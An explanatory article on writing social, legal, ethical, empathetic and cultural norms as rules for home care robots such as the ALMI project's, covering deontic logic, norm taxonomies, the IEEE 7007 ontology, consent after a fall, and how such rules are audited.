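# Writing legal, ethical and social norms for robots, and auditing robots against them

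## Norms, values and commitments in a robot

A norm is a standard for what someone must, may or must not do in given circumstances. Statutes, codes of professional ethics and ordinary good manners all contain norms. Many more norms apply to a robot in a home or on a hospital ward than to one behind a factory fence, because its actions affect the safety, privacy and dignity of the people around it. Researchers in computer science, law and philosophy are working on ways to write these norms as rules that a robot can apply, and to check whether the robot follows them.

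UNESCO, the OECD and the engineering body IEEE, among others, have published general principles or standards for artificial intelligence. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* that principles at this level set only broad requirements, such as respect for privacy, wellbeing and autonomy. They give an engineer little help in deciding what a particular robot should do in a particular kitchen.

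### A care robot at home

Calinescu and colleagues work through the problem using a robot from the ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) project. The project combined software for perception, speech recognition and planning with TIAGo, a PAL Robotics mobile robot with an arm. The robot is intended for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments who lives at home. The project team chose two jobs for it with prospective users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona. The robot helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by fetching ingredients and reminding the user of the steps, and it calls emergency support if it finds the user lying on the floor or if there is a fire.

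Thinking about norms meant that the robot also had to give mealtime reminders, check whether the user was busy with something it should not interrupt, and find out whether a fallen user agreed to a call for help. The robot's capabilities also affect which norms are relevant. A camera that can spot a fall also films the user and any visitors, so fitting one raises privacy questions that would not arise without it.

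In ordinary English, one of the resulting rules is that at mealtime the robot must tell the user within ten minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case it must remind the user later. Another is that if the robot finds the user on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user is responsive and does not assent to the call, in which case it must not call during the next minute.

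### Obligation, permission and prohibition

There are three kinds of norm. An obligation requires an act (the robot must call for help after a fall), a permission allows one (the robot may enter the kitchen while the user cooks), and a prohibition forbids one (the robot must not pass on the user's health details). In deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies these notions, all three can be defined from any one of them. In the traditional scheme, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), an act is impermissible if omitting it is obligatory, permissible if omitting it is not obligatory, and optional if neither the act nor its omission is obligatory. Every act is then either obligatory, optional or impermissible, and only one of these. The scheme assumes that no act is both obligatory and impermissible, but rules collected from lawyers, nurses and engineers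 can easily violate that assumption.

Obligation also differs from necessity. Whatever is necessary is true, but people and machines can and do violate obligations. A rule in a robot's specification is therefore no evidence of what the robot did.

Permission is harder to define than the other two. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in the Gifford Archives' *The Analysis of Norms*, argued against treating "permitted" as another word for "not forbidden", because new kinds of act keep appearing and whoever issues the norms will not have considered most of them. He called an act weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if, roughly, the authority has considered it and decided to allow it. The rule about falls leaves room for weak permission, because once the minute of holding off has passed, its wording neither requires the robot to call nor forbids it. Designers have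 to choose a default for cases like this that the rules leave open. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, describe a permissive default, under which everything not forbidden is acceptable, and a restrictive one, under which only expressly permitted or obligatory acts are.

Von Wright also distinguished degrees of strong permission. With a bare toleration, the authority undertakes not to interfere with the act but does nothing to stop others from interfering. If it also forbids others to hinder the act, the holder of the permission has a right. If it commands others to make the act possible, the holder has a claim. In this sense, a user's freedom to refuse help would be a right only if the people who run the robot are forbidden to override the refusal.

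### Kept or broken, served more or less

A value is something people hold to be worth promoting or protecting, such as wellbeing, privacy or autonomy. An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) describes norms as the restrictive and obligatory side of morality and values as its attractive side. Sileno and Zurek treat compliance with a norm as binary: if an obligation applies and the assessor has the necessary information, the conduct either complies or does not. But conduct can serve a value to a greater or lesser degree, damage it, or leave it unaffected. Sometimes a person assessing a robot can only rank one course of action above another, without assigning numbers, and some pairs may be impossible to rank.

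A robot's compliance with a norm can diverge from how well it promotes the value behind that norm. Suppose the robot announces lunch six minutes after mealtime and the user hears it but stays in her chair and eats nothing. The robot has kept the norm but done little for her wellbeing. If it announces lunch after twelve minutes and she eats well, it has broken the norm but done more for her wellbeing. Sileno and Zurek treat checking whether the norms are adequate as a separate task from checking compliance, because a set of norms may fail to promote the values that motivated it.

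Principles, such as "respect the user's privacy", are norms that work rather like values, and a robot never finishes complying with them. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the legal philosopher Robert Alexy calls rules definitive commands, which a person either complies with or does not. He says principles require people to realise something "to the greatest extent possible given the legal and factual possibilities". The legal possibilities depend largely on opposing principles, so applying a principle means balancing it against others.

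A robot might also break a norm for the sake of a value. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) holds that the norm still applies in such a case, that the action remains prohibited, and that the decision reflects only the system's priorities. If the rule itself contains an exception for refusal, however, a robot that holds off calling because the user refused has complied. Without that exception, the same behaviour is a breach, though perhaps a defensible one, so an auditor cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the robot complied.

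### A fallen user who refuses help

Suppose the user slips in the kitchen. The robot finds her on the floor and asks whether to call for help, and she says no.

The law affects what the robot should do next. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) cites British care regulations of 2014, under which the treatment of people who use care services should ensure their privacy, autonomy and independence. The General Data Protection Regulation and the EU AI Act are binding for robots intended for the European Union, such as ALMI's, and a call that reports her condition discloses personal data. She may have an injury that neither she nor the robot can detect, which is an ethical reason to call, but respect for her choices is a reason to leave the decision to her. Custom affects how the robot should act, since a human carer would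 ask before doing anything and would address her by the title she prefers.

Townsend and colleagues sort such norms under five labels (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, or SLEEC) but draw no sharp boundaries between them, since one action can fall under several. The consequences of a breach do differ, as breaking a custom may cause embarrassment or shame, while breaking a law may mean a civil action or a failure to meet a statutory requirement.

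Norms can still conflict after they have been sorted. A call may be best for the user's wellbeing, while silence may be best for her autonomy. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, define a normative conflict as a situation in which an agent ought to perform each of two actions but cannot perform both. In their example, a care robot's user refuses medication, and the right course depends on how critical the medicine is and how urgently the user needs it. They hold that people, not the robot, make the moral choice beforehand, and that the robot carries it out by following rules those people have written.

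The ALMI rule is one such choice, and its first version was flawed. It forbade the call whenever the user did not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would have withheld help from the user who needed it most. Calinescu and colleagues fixed this by limiting the exception to responsive users. The robot must therefore check whether the user is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether an answer comes. One could still object that a refusal which protects the user for only sixty seconds is barely a refusal. That objection concerns the balance the designers struck, so it would apply even to a robot that followed their rule perfectly.

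### Ethics settled in advance and ethics worked out on the spot

Some designs leave more of the moral reasoning to the machine. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 article by the philosopher James Moor, distinguishes four types of agent. Ethical-impact agents are those whose actions merely have ethical consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, such as a cash machine that gives out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that warns pilots they are too close to the ground. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a situation and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

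*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) restates Moor's implicit and explicit categories for engineers. An implicitly ethical system makes ethical decisions because of its specification and design, without considering which action is right, while an explicitly ethical system considers that question when it decides. A care robot that only matches events to finished rules is implicit by this definition. Moor's definition of explicit was looser. He included Isaac Asimov's fictional robots because they consult their three laws before acting, and on that reading a robot that consults a list of rules with exceptions is close to the border between implicit and explicit.

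Explicit reasoning can go wrong in ways that its developers do not foresee. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart-home controller that evaluated its options by the principle of double effect, a doctrine with roots in Catholic theology about actions that have both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must never be the means to a good one. The developers gave "lights on" a score of −1, because lighting uses resources, and "people are safe" a score of +10. In a night-time fire, people needed the lights on to see their way out. The controller therefore classed evacuating them with the lights on as impermissible, because it used a bad consequence to achieve a good one.

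Each line of that model looks sensible on its own, and stakeholders could easily have approved it. Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval of the stated values does not show that a system will act on them. They hold the developer or deployer responsible for an explicitly ethical system, because the system is not a full moral agent.

### Commitments and audits

A commitment is a stated undertaking by the people who make or operate a robot, not by the robot itself, that the robot will respect a value or follow a norm. *Principles of Robotics* (2016), a British set of rules for people who build and use robots, states that humans are the responsible agents and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy, as far as is practicable. A commitment resembles a promise, and von Wright's chapter in the Gifford Archives explains that an authority that has promised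 not to interfere with someone must not interfere. Similarly, a manufacturer that tells customers its robot will keep their medical details confidential binds itself to a norm, which it would not do by merely valuing privacy.

An audit compares commitments with evidence and produces a finding that a second examiner should be able to check by repeating the comparison with the same material. It overlaps with verification, which Dennis and Fisher define as establishing that a system under construction conforms to its specified requirements. But a robot with a verified design may work for years with a failing microphone, and an audit can examine the record of those years. The finding has to identify the commitment, the episode and the evidence, and state whether the robot kept the commitment, broke it, or left too little evidence to tell.

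*Springdrift* (2026), a system for running software agents based on language models, produces part of such a record. Its rule system lists, with each verdict, all the rules that fired, in order. A reviewer can follow the reasoning step by step but cannot tell from the list alone whether the facts fed into the rules were true. For a home robot, the reviewer would also need sensor readings.

An auditor cannot check a robot against the statement "The robot respects privacy" as written, because it doesn't specify when the robot must do or avoid anything, so no log entry could count as a breach. Respecting privacy is also a matter of degree, and as Townsend and colleagues (2022) observe, the phrase has different meanings and sanctions in social, legal, ethical and cultural settings. Two auditors could read the same log and reach opposite findings without either making a mistake, if one noted that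 the robot never sent out a picture and the other that it filmed the user all day.

Townsend and colleagues give an example of a narrower rule: in dealings with others, protect the confidentiality of the user's sensitive personal information unless the user permits disclosure. Any disclosure without prior permission is a breach, so an auditor can check the rule by comparing the disclosures, the permissions and their times. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that a set of rules about privacy does not necessarily capture everything that respect for privacy involves. This rule, for example, does not cover the all-day filming. A finding that the robot kept the rule is about disclosure, and it supports the wider claim about privacy only to the extent that the rule captures what respect for privacy involves.

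Tracing the broad claim to the narrow finding and back requires an unbroken series of links. Calinescu and colleagues list this traceability, a mapping between high-level normative concepts and low-level actions, among the unsolved engineering problems. The links for the user who refuses help are as follows.

| Link | The fallen user |
|---|---|
| Value | The user's autonomy |
| Principle | "Respect the user's autonomy" |
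| Proxy (something observable that stands in for the value) | Her assent to a call, which the robot can ask for and hear |
| Rule | After a fall, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she is responsive and does not assent; in that case do not call for one minute |
| Behaviour | The robot asks, hears "no" and holds off |
| Record | The times of the fall, the question, the answer and any call |
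| Finding | The robot kept the rule, broke it, or left too little evidence to tell |

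## Kinds of rules that have been distinguished

Researchers have sorted rules like the one about the fallen user by where they come from, their logical role, whether anything may override them, how closely they depend on one physical setting, or the part of daily life they cover. Each scheme matters in practice to an engineer or auditor if moving a rule from one class to another would change what the robot does or what happens after a breach.

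### Social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules

The five SLEEC labels sort rules broadly by source. In their 2022 article, Townsend and colleagues illustrate the labels with a single norm, dignity in adult care, and give a principle and an example action under each label.

| Label | Principle | Rule for a care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Respect the user's personal and social identity | Address the user by her preferred title, such as Professor or Rabbi |
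| Legal | Ensure the user's privacy, autonomy and independence | Keep her sensitive information confidential unless she permits disclosure |
| Ethical | Let the user choose her care and support | Let her make her own tea if she has said she prefers to |
| Empathetic | Treat the user with compassion and help her use the abilities she has | Leave doors open so that she can move about |
| Cultural | Help the user keep to a religious way of life | Include help with religious vestments in the care routine |

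The labels on these principles only loosely match their source documents. The legal principle comes from the British care regulations of 2014, but the social one comes from official guidance by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, a British public body, rather than from custom as such. Townsend and colleagues treat empathy as a human capacity to notice whether things go well or badly for other people, rather than as a separate body of norms. In their view, it supports reasoning about social, legal and ethical norms alike. They do not expect to build it into a robot, because it depends on imagination. An "empathetic" rule is therefore one that reflects the empathy of the people who wrote it.

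A SLEEC rule, whatever its label, governs how a robot responds to particular circumstances. Such rules do not determine the system's overall objectives, according to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026). For example, a rule can require the ALMI robot to delay a mealtime reminder, but its job of helping to cook pasta comes from elsewhere in its design.

The label has no effect on how a robot carries out the rule. In the rule language that Calinescu and colleagues use, a rule has an identifier, a trigger, a response and, optionally, conditions, a deadline and "unless" clauses, with no place for a SLEEC label. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) do record it in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, where the form for describing a goal includes a field for its class. For a sensor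 network that monitors a patient's vital signs, they labelled the goal of obtaining the patient's consent as ethical, legal and social. But the templates that turn goals into rules don't use this field, so relabelling the consent goal as purely legal would not change the system's behaviour. The templates do use another field, which states whether the system has to achieve something or maintain it. An "achieve" goal becomes a when–then rule, while a "maintain" goal becomes a condition that has to hold for as long as some situation lasts.

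### Regulative and constitutive norms

A regulative norm directs conduct by obliging, permitting or forbidding something. A constitutive norm defines what counts as what. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on software agents that learn to follow norms, gives constitutive norms the form "in context Y, A counts as B". The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, who described such norms as building institutional facts out of brute facts. In Alcaraz's example, it is a brute fact that someone walked out of a shop with an item without paying. This counts as theft, an institutional fact, if the person is not the store's manager.

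A care robot's rules about consent depend on norms of this kind. When the robot has just asked whether to call for help, some norm has to establish that a spoken "no" from the user counts as a refusal. Designers also have to decide whether a shake of the head counts and whether a visiting neighbour may answer for the user. Instead of narrowing the exception in ALMI's first rule about falls, its designers could have added a constitutive norm under which only a responsive user's answer, and not an unconscious user's silence, counts as withholding assent.

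A program has to apply constitutive norms first, because they turn sensor readings into the facts that regulative norms refer to. In an earlier design by Neufeld that Alcaraz builds on, a learning agent receives a set of labels for each state it visits, and constitutive norms determine from those labels whether it has violated a norm. Unlike a regulative norm, a constitutive norm can't be broken, only misapplied, for instance when a robot mishears the user. If a robot called for help against the user's wishes, an auditor has to check both whether it classified her answer correctly and whether it then did what the regulative norm required.

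### Hard and soft ethics

Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish norms that can give way to others from norms that cannot, using terms from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In their usage, hard ethics consists of non-negotiable constraints, such as safety and certification. Soft ethics covers values such as autonomy, privacy and fairness, which can be interpreted in context and traded off in controlled ways. A system that adapts while it runs may adjust how it serves the soft values but must keep the hard constraints fixed.

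Their case study shows such a trade-off. A patient switches from full to partial monitoring while the system is still tracking her vital signs outdoors. Her choice requires the tracking to stop, but the system's engineer objected that switching off the physical sensors would compromise the system's integrity. The engineer and two specialists in software requirements agreed to keep collecting the data, but to anonymize it and change how the system transmits it. They dropped the requirement that had restricted outdoor tracking, so the sensors keep running despite the patient's choice.

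This was a small trial, and no patient took part in the negotiation. It also shows that whole values are difficult to sort into hard and soft. Privacy is on the soft list, yet Silva Junior and colleagues include data-protection regulations among the sources for the consent goal. A legal duty is not negotiable just because the value behind it usually is. The distinction works better for individual rules, since a robot might be free to decide when to switch off its camera but not whether to sell the pictures. However, the form for describing goals has no field for hardness, so a reader could not tell from a completed form which requirements the designers considered open to trade-offs.

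### Abstract norms and physical settings

Many norms apply in more than one place, with different people, objects and movements in each. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) distinguish an abstract norm from its meaning in a particular physical setting. They group norms into institutions, each consisting of roles, actions, artefacts and the norms that link them. In football, for example, the roles include goalkeeper and referee, the actions include attacking and defending, and the artefacts include the ball and the goals.

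The framework has three types of norm. An obligation norm requires whoever holds a role to perform an action, as in "a buyer must pay a seller". A modal norm governs where, how or in what order people act, as when the customer must pay before the waiter serves the food. A cardinality norm sets the minimum and maximum number of agents that may hold a role, such as one goalkeeper per team. Designers can also express prohibitions with the qualifier "must not".

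To use an institution, a designer supplies a grounding, which assigns roles to particular people or robots, actions to behaviours they can perform, and artefacts to physical objects. Children playing football in a meadow do the same when they agree that two trees are the goalposts. Tomic and colleagues connect this step with Searle's account, since the trees count as goalposts in that game. The meaning of a norm is then the set of all trajectories, or sequences of states over time, that satisfy it. Behaviour adheres to the institution if its trajectory satisfies every norm.

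In one example from Tomic and colleagues, a Nao robot buys a battery from Sally with cash. Paying and giving goods are both grounded in the behaviour "give". If Nao hands over the cash and Sally then hands over the battery, the exchange satisfies all the norms. If Sally hands back the cash instead, she breaks a modal norm, "use", which requires the object she gives to be the battery. She still meets her obligation to give the goods, because "must" is defined as requiring the agent to perform the right behaviour at least once, whatever the object, and returning cash counts as giving. People who agree that "the seller must give the goods" could therefore judge Sally differently if they defined "must" differently.

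With this separation, a care provider could write "the carer asks the resident before calling the emergency service" once, and ground it in a spoken question for one robot and a touchscreen prompt for another. Tomic and colleagues did something similar with a chasing game, replacing a robot runner with a child by changing only the assignment of roles. They left for later work cases where several institutions apply at once, such as when children play a game at a school whose own rules still hold. A care robot often faces this situation, because the household and the health service each have their own norms.

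### The IEEE 7007 ontology

IEEE 7007-2021, a standard published in November 2021 (IEEE, 2021), classifies norms and also provides a vocabulary for the plans, personal data, explanations and breaches related to them. It is a set of ontologies, which are formal specifications of the concepts a community uses, the relations between them and the axioms that limit how they may be interpreted. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini et al., 2023) describes a small top-level ontology that defines general terms such as situation, event and plan, and four parts that build on it. The axioms are written in the Common Logic Interchange Format, a notation for first-order logic.

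**Norms and ethical principles.** Here, an ethical theory limits the plans an agent can choose from. A care robot, for example, might choose only from plans that a theory of medical duty allows. The agent perceives a situation, selects a plan and acts, and its actions may or may not satisfy the relevant norms. An Agent Role attaches capabilities, rights and obligations to a position such as caregiver. An Action Rationale records the justification for an action, such as the principle of autonomy when a robot accepts an elderly person's refusal of medicine. An Ethical Dilemma is a case where the norms for an action conflict or no option is clearly acceptable.

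**Data privacy and protection.** Personal data is any information artefact about a person, and health data is a subcategory. A controller, such as a hospital, administers a data access process under an access policy. The policy implements a principle such as privacy by design. Consent is a three-term relation. In an example from Houghtaling and colleagues, John consents to share his medical record with a hospital as part of its admission process, which is narrower than consenting to disclosure in general.

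**Transparency and accountability.** An explanation addresses a particular audience's transparency concern. The agent selects an explanation plan, which determines what to explain and how. If a head nurse asks a medicine-delivery robot why a dose was late, the robot might answer that another nurse cancelled the order, which is intrinsic data under the standard, or that the medicine was unavailable, which is extrinsic data. Stock files and nurses' logs would supply the provenance, so the nurse could judge the answer's reliability.

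**Ethical violation management.** This part covers what happens when an agent fails to conform to a norm. Houghtaling and colleagues use the example of a care robot that does not dispense medicine at the prescribed time. With a few terms from Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues (2021), in *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems*, the case looks like this:

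1. The late dose is a Norm Violation, an event in which the robot fails to conform to a norm that applies to its situation. Here the norm is non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm.
2. A human operator acts as the Ethical Behaviour Monitor and detects the violation. A software component could also fill this role. The monitor may record what happened as a Norm Violation Incident.
3. The violation leads to a Responsibility Ascription, a social process in which someone with authority assigns responsibility.
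4. An Ascription Justification supports the decision by setting out its grounds. One of them is Event Causation: someone assembled a component incorrectly, and the component malfunctioned.
5. The authority holds the company that designed the robot responsible, or divides responsibility between the designers and the people who delivered and configured the robot.

The standard treats legal and ethical violations differently. Someone held responsible for breaching a legal norm may also face a liability sanction. According to Prestes and colleagues, an autonomous system can never be responsible for breaching a legal norm, and it can share responsibility for certain ethical violations only as a member of a team under human direction. Houghtaling and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that such a system has neither legal personality nor the moral agency to tell right from wrong.

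The ontology gives an auditor standard headings for a case file, but Houghtaling and colleagues emphasise that it prescribes no particular norms or ethical theories and does not define how to implement a system. A team that adopted it would still have to decide when a dose counts as late. Many developers use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which is less expressive than the standard's own notation, so they can only approximate the standard's axioms.

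### Categories for everyday physical norms

Many of the norms that matter in a shared kitchen or corridor are unwritten. Two benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, sort these norms into categories.

Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EGONORMIA*, built 1,853 multiple-choice questions from first-person videos, asking what the person behind the camera should do next and why. They sort norms into seven categories by the social objective each one serves:

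- Safety covers psychological harm such as stress as well as physical harm.
- Privacy covers possessions and private spaces as well as information.
- Proxemics concerns personal space.
- Politeness concerns behaviour that shows respect.
- Cooperation means working with someone towards a shared goal, such as lifting a heavy box.
- Coordination, or proactivity, means adjusting one's actions in advance to fit other people's.
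- Communication, or legibility, means making one's intentions clear.

The categories are mainly meant to help decide which norm matters more when norms conflict. In one question, a hiker's partner is stuck in the mud, and the hiker must weigh the safety of keeping a distance against the duty to help.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, use five dimensions that are closer to areas of everyday life. Their benchmark has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven tasks.

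| Dimension | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Public rules | Crossing a road; waiting in a queue |
| Etiquette and interaction | Not interrupting; giving way; approaching people before talking to them |
| Resource responsibility | Turning off taps; returning shared objects; washing used dishes |
| Privacy and ownership | Staying out of private rooms; respecting belongings |
| Social relationships | Giving priority to an elder |

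The two sets of categories would classify some norms differently. NormAct, which has no safety category, lists using a pedestrian crossing as a public rule, but EgoNormia would probably put it under safety. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their dimensions are not exhaustive or valid for every culture, and that some public-rule tasks overlap with formal regulations.

Zhao and colleagues also distinguish a category from a rule. For crossing a road, their category cue is a reminder to follow traffic rules, and their specific cue is an instruction to use the crossing. Over all eleven tasks combined, the AI planners they tested complied more often when given a category cue than when given no cue, and most often when given a specific one. For crossing a road, however, the specific cue worked less well than the category cue.

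### One rule under every scheme

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* and other work on SLEEC use a rule about curtains that fits several classes at once.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare robot that must open the curtains when the user tells it to, unless she is undressed. If she is undressed, the robot must leave them closed and explain why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them anyway.

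| Scheme | Sorts by | The curtain rule | Effect of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLEEC labels | Source or concern | Ethical (her choice), social or cultural (modesty), empathetic (distress) | None on the robot's actions |
| Regulative and constitutive | Logical role | Regulative, but dependent on definitions of "undressed" and "highly distressed" | Definitions apply first and supply the facts |
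| Hard and soft ethics | Firmness | Soft, since modesty gives way to distress | Determines whether an exception is allowed |
| Tomic and colleagues | Abstraction and type of norm | An obligation to open the curtains, with exceptions that need a new qualifier | Determines which trajectories comply |
| IEEE 7007 | Place in an account of an agent's conduct | A norm; her request and her modesty pose an Ethical Dilemma | Legal or ethical status affects who can be responsible |
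| EgoNormia | Social objective | Privacy, cooperation and communication | Helps people or models rank norms |
| NormAct | Area of everyday life | Closest to privacy and ownership | Can serve as a reminder to a model |

The distinction between obligations and prohibitions affects the robot's behaviour most directly. In a flood example from Houghtaling and colleagues, a rule forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area. When the destination is unsafe, the prohibition becomes active and disables the evacuation action. An obligation with the same content would have the opposite effect.

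Constitutive norms can change what the robot does without anyone editing the regulative rule. If wearing a dressing gown counts as being undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed, and if it doesn't, the robot opens them. Firmness affects which exceptions designers can write or keep. If they treated modesty as a hard constraint, they would have to delete the clause about distress. Grounding determines which physical movement carries out the rule, so a robot needs a different movement for blinds than for curtains, even though the abstract norm is the same.

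The SLEEC labels and the benchmark categories can help a design team notice a missing concern or decide whether to consult a lawyer or a nurse, although experts may disagree about which value a rule serves. The "legal" label also affects which sanctions are possible after a breach and who can bear responsibility. The labels and categories do not change what a robot does if it only matches events to finished rules. If the robot's planner is a language model, however, even a broad category can affect its behaviour when it appears in the instructions, as the category cues did in NormAct.

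## How values such as privacy and wellbeing are turned into rules

To write a rule, a design team has to turn a value into something the robot can do at a particular moment. Townsend and colleagues set out a process for this in a 2022 article and tried it on a robot that helps people get dressed. Calinescu and colleagues restated the process in 2026 and applied it to the ALMI robot. In their version, the team first lists the robot's capabilities.

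### The steps and the people involved

1. Engineers list what the robot can sense and do. The dressing robot has cameras, voice recognition, a speaker, a touchscreen, a link to a human support team, and control over the lights and curtains. Its user also wears a smartwatch that detects falls.
2. The team chooses the principles that matter for this robot in its setting. Townsend and colleagues start with seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including non-maleficence and justice, and add principles from laws, professional codes, religious doctrine and custom.
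3. For each principle, the team looks for proxies, which are things the robot can observe or do that stand in for the principle. In the dressing example, consent and the user's instructions stand in for autonomy.
4. The team maps the proxies to the capabilities that could serve or damage them. Voice recognition lets the robot hear both instructions and consent, so the team linked it to autonomy.
5. The team uses these links to write preliminary rules, such as "when the robot cannot find a garment, it should inform the user".
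6. The team looks for circumstances in which a preliminary rule would harm another principle, and writes a defeater, or "unless" clause, for each. It then examines the longer rule in the same way.

In the first version of the rule about opening the curtains, the robot obeyed the user, which served her autonomy. The exception for when she is undressed protects her privacy, but Townsend and colleagues recorded it as a loss for her autonomy and psychological health, since a refusal might upset her. They therefore re-examined the rule and added an exception for high distress, which favours autonomy and psychological health at the expense of privacy. They also mention a possible exception for night-time, when the robot can open the curtains with the lights off and not expose her, without sacrificing any of these values.

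Someone can always think of another exception to a rule. Townsend and colleagues stop refining their rules when further changes would obviously add nothing. Calinescu and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop formal stopping criteria.

Both groups want many kinds of people to take part, including users, lawyers, ethicists, regulators and engineers. Townsend and colleagues add carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups and members of the public. Roboticists explain the hardware, and all the participants consider how each capability could affect each principle. The participants also judge which principle matters most in a given situation, because Townsend and colleagues do not rank the principles in advance. Townsend and colleagues don't expect discussion to settle every dispute, and they warn that it can expose deeper disagreement than people expected. They think the main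 benefit of discussion is that it makes the resulting rules legitimate.

### Privacy and a camera in the home

Suppose a team is considering adding a camera to the ALMI robot to detect falls. The team must first decide what privacy protects in this home. For their dressing robot, Townsend and colleagues arrived at two proxies for privacy: visual privacy, which means not intruding on the user while she is undressed, and informational privacy, which means handling her data properly.

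*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed 43 papers and found three privacy concerns. A robot may invade the privacy of bystanders, its constant presence may intrude on private spaces, and it may collect data continuously or aggressively. A team writing privacy rules from this list would notice that a robot might film all day, which a rule about disclosure would miss. However, the 43 papers came from researchers in North America and Western Europe, so the list may omit concerns that matter elsewhere.

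After mapping these proxies to capabilities, the team may decide to change the robot instead of writing a rule. Townsend and colleagues point out that a motion sensor using infrared or ultrasound may have little effect on privacy, while one using a camera raises more concern. The team could also use a smartwatch to detect falls, although that works only while the user is wearing it.

If the camera stays, the team has to write rules for it. One preliminary rule for the dressing robot is to call support by video when the user is distressed and fully dressed. The designers also gave the robot a voice-only call, because the user might be undressed when she needs help. A team could adapt this for ALMI by having it call by video after a fall, or by voice only if the user is undressed. A nurse might then object that a support worker needs to see an undressed user who is bleeding and cannot speak.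 That would justify a second exception, which favours the user's safety over her privacy.

To apply the adapted rule, the robot has to detect whether the user is dressed, probably with its camera. The rule therefore limits what the support team sees, but not what the camera captures. Townsend and colleagues cover the robot's own data with a separate legal rule, which requires the robot to collect only the minimum personal information. An auditor could not check compliance with this rule until someone had specified which images the robot may keep and for how long.

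A condition that protects one value can also create a duty under another. For example, if the robot uses emotion-recognition software to detect distress, the law may require it to tell the user that it does. Townsend and colleagues wrote a further rule to cover this.

### Autonomy and consent to a call for help

When a user falls, the relevant principle is autonomy, with her assent as the proxy. Calinescu and colleagues mapped assent to a measure called humanAssents, which the robot obtains through voice recognition. The preliminary rule required the robot to call emergency support after a fall, and lack of assent became the defeater, the condition that overrides the rule. They needed a second measure, userResponsive, to limit this exception to responsive users.

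Under the revised rule, the robot calls for help without the user's answer if she is unconscious. This can be called presumed consent, which *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) ranks below actual and apparent consent. The article acknowledges that medical and rescue robots must act quickly to prevent a larger harm, but it questions whether a robot should ever presume consent, because this starts to erode personal autonomy. In ALMI's case, people made the presumption beforehand and wrote it into the rule. The robot decides only whether the user is responsive, but it can be wrong. If she declines too quietly for the microphone to pick up, the robot will treat her as unresponsive and call anyway.

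The call for an unconscious user might not need to rest on consent. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) notes that the General Data Protection Regulation allows other legal grounds for processing health data, such as a person's vital interests. A team that relied on this ground would record a different principle behind the call, that of preventing harm.

### Missing capabilities and cancelled projects

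A team cannot write a usable rule about something the robot cannot sense or do, so working through the principles may show that the robot needs more equipment or software. For example, concern for the user's wellbeing and autonomy led to the ALMI robot's mealtime reminders. Calinescu and colleagues also argue that if a care robot can tell that a patient is unwell, the duty of care means it should also be able to call for help.

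New capabilities can cause new problems. For example, to find out whether a fallen user is responsive, the robot has to listen or watch for a reply, which raises privacy concerns again. The team may have to revise the capabilities and the rules in turn several times before both are stable.

Sometimes they never become stable, and Calinescu and colleagues hold that the project should then stop. They give three possible grounds for cancelling a robot:

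- The stakeholders cannot agree on the requirements.
- The robot needs a further capability that is technically impossible or too expensive.
- The robot is no longer useful once the team has removed the capabilities that caused problems.

If a household allowed no cameras or microphones, for instance, the ALMI robot could not see a fall or hear a refusal, so there would be little point in giving it the emergency job. Calinescu and colleagues count cancellation as a positive outcome because it avoids deploying a robot that could violate norms, and because it may reveal gaps in regulation or technology.

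Townsend and colleagues are more willing to continue despite disagreement, which they do not regard as a failure. They suggest identifying the disputes that nobody can resolve and agreeing on a policy for handling them. Neither work specifies how much disagreement should end a project. Without a threshold, a company that has already paid for a prototype may be tempted to treat every dispute as one that a policy can handle.

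### A record for each normative goal

Months later, a team may not remember why it wrote a particular exception. Silva Junior and colleagues keep the reasons in a standard form, with one form for each normative goal. This is their entry for a patient's consent in the body sensor network, the system that monitors vital signs:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Normative goal | Consent to monitoring of vital signs |
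| Type | Achieve |
| Source | Healthcare and data-protection regulations; medical ethics |
| Class | Ethical, legal and social |
| Principle | Autonomy |
| Proxy | Assent or consent |
| Added value | Preserves the patient's autonomy and reduces intrusion on her privacy |
| Condition | The patient has been told the purpose and protocol, and consents to full tracking |
| Event | The system has obtained consent to full tracking |
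| Context event | The system meets the user |
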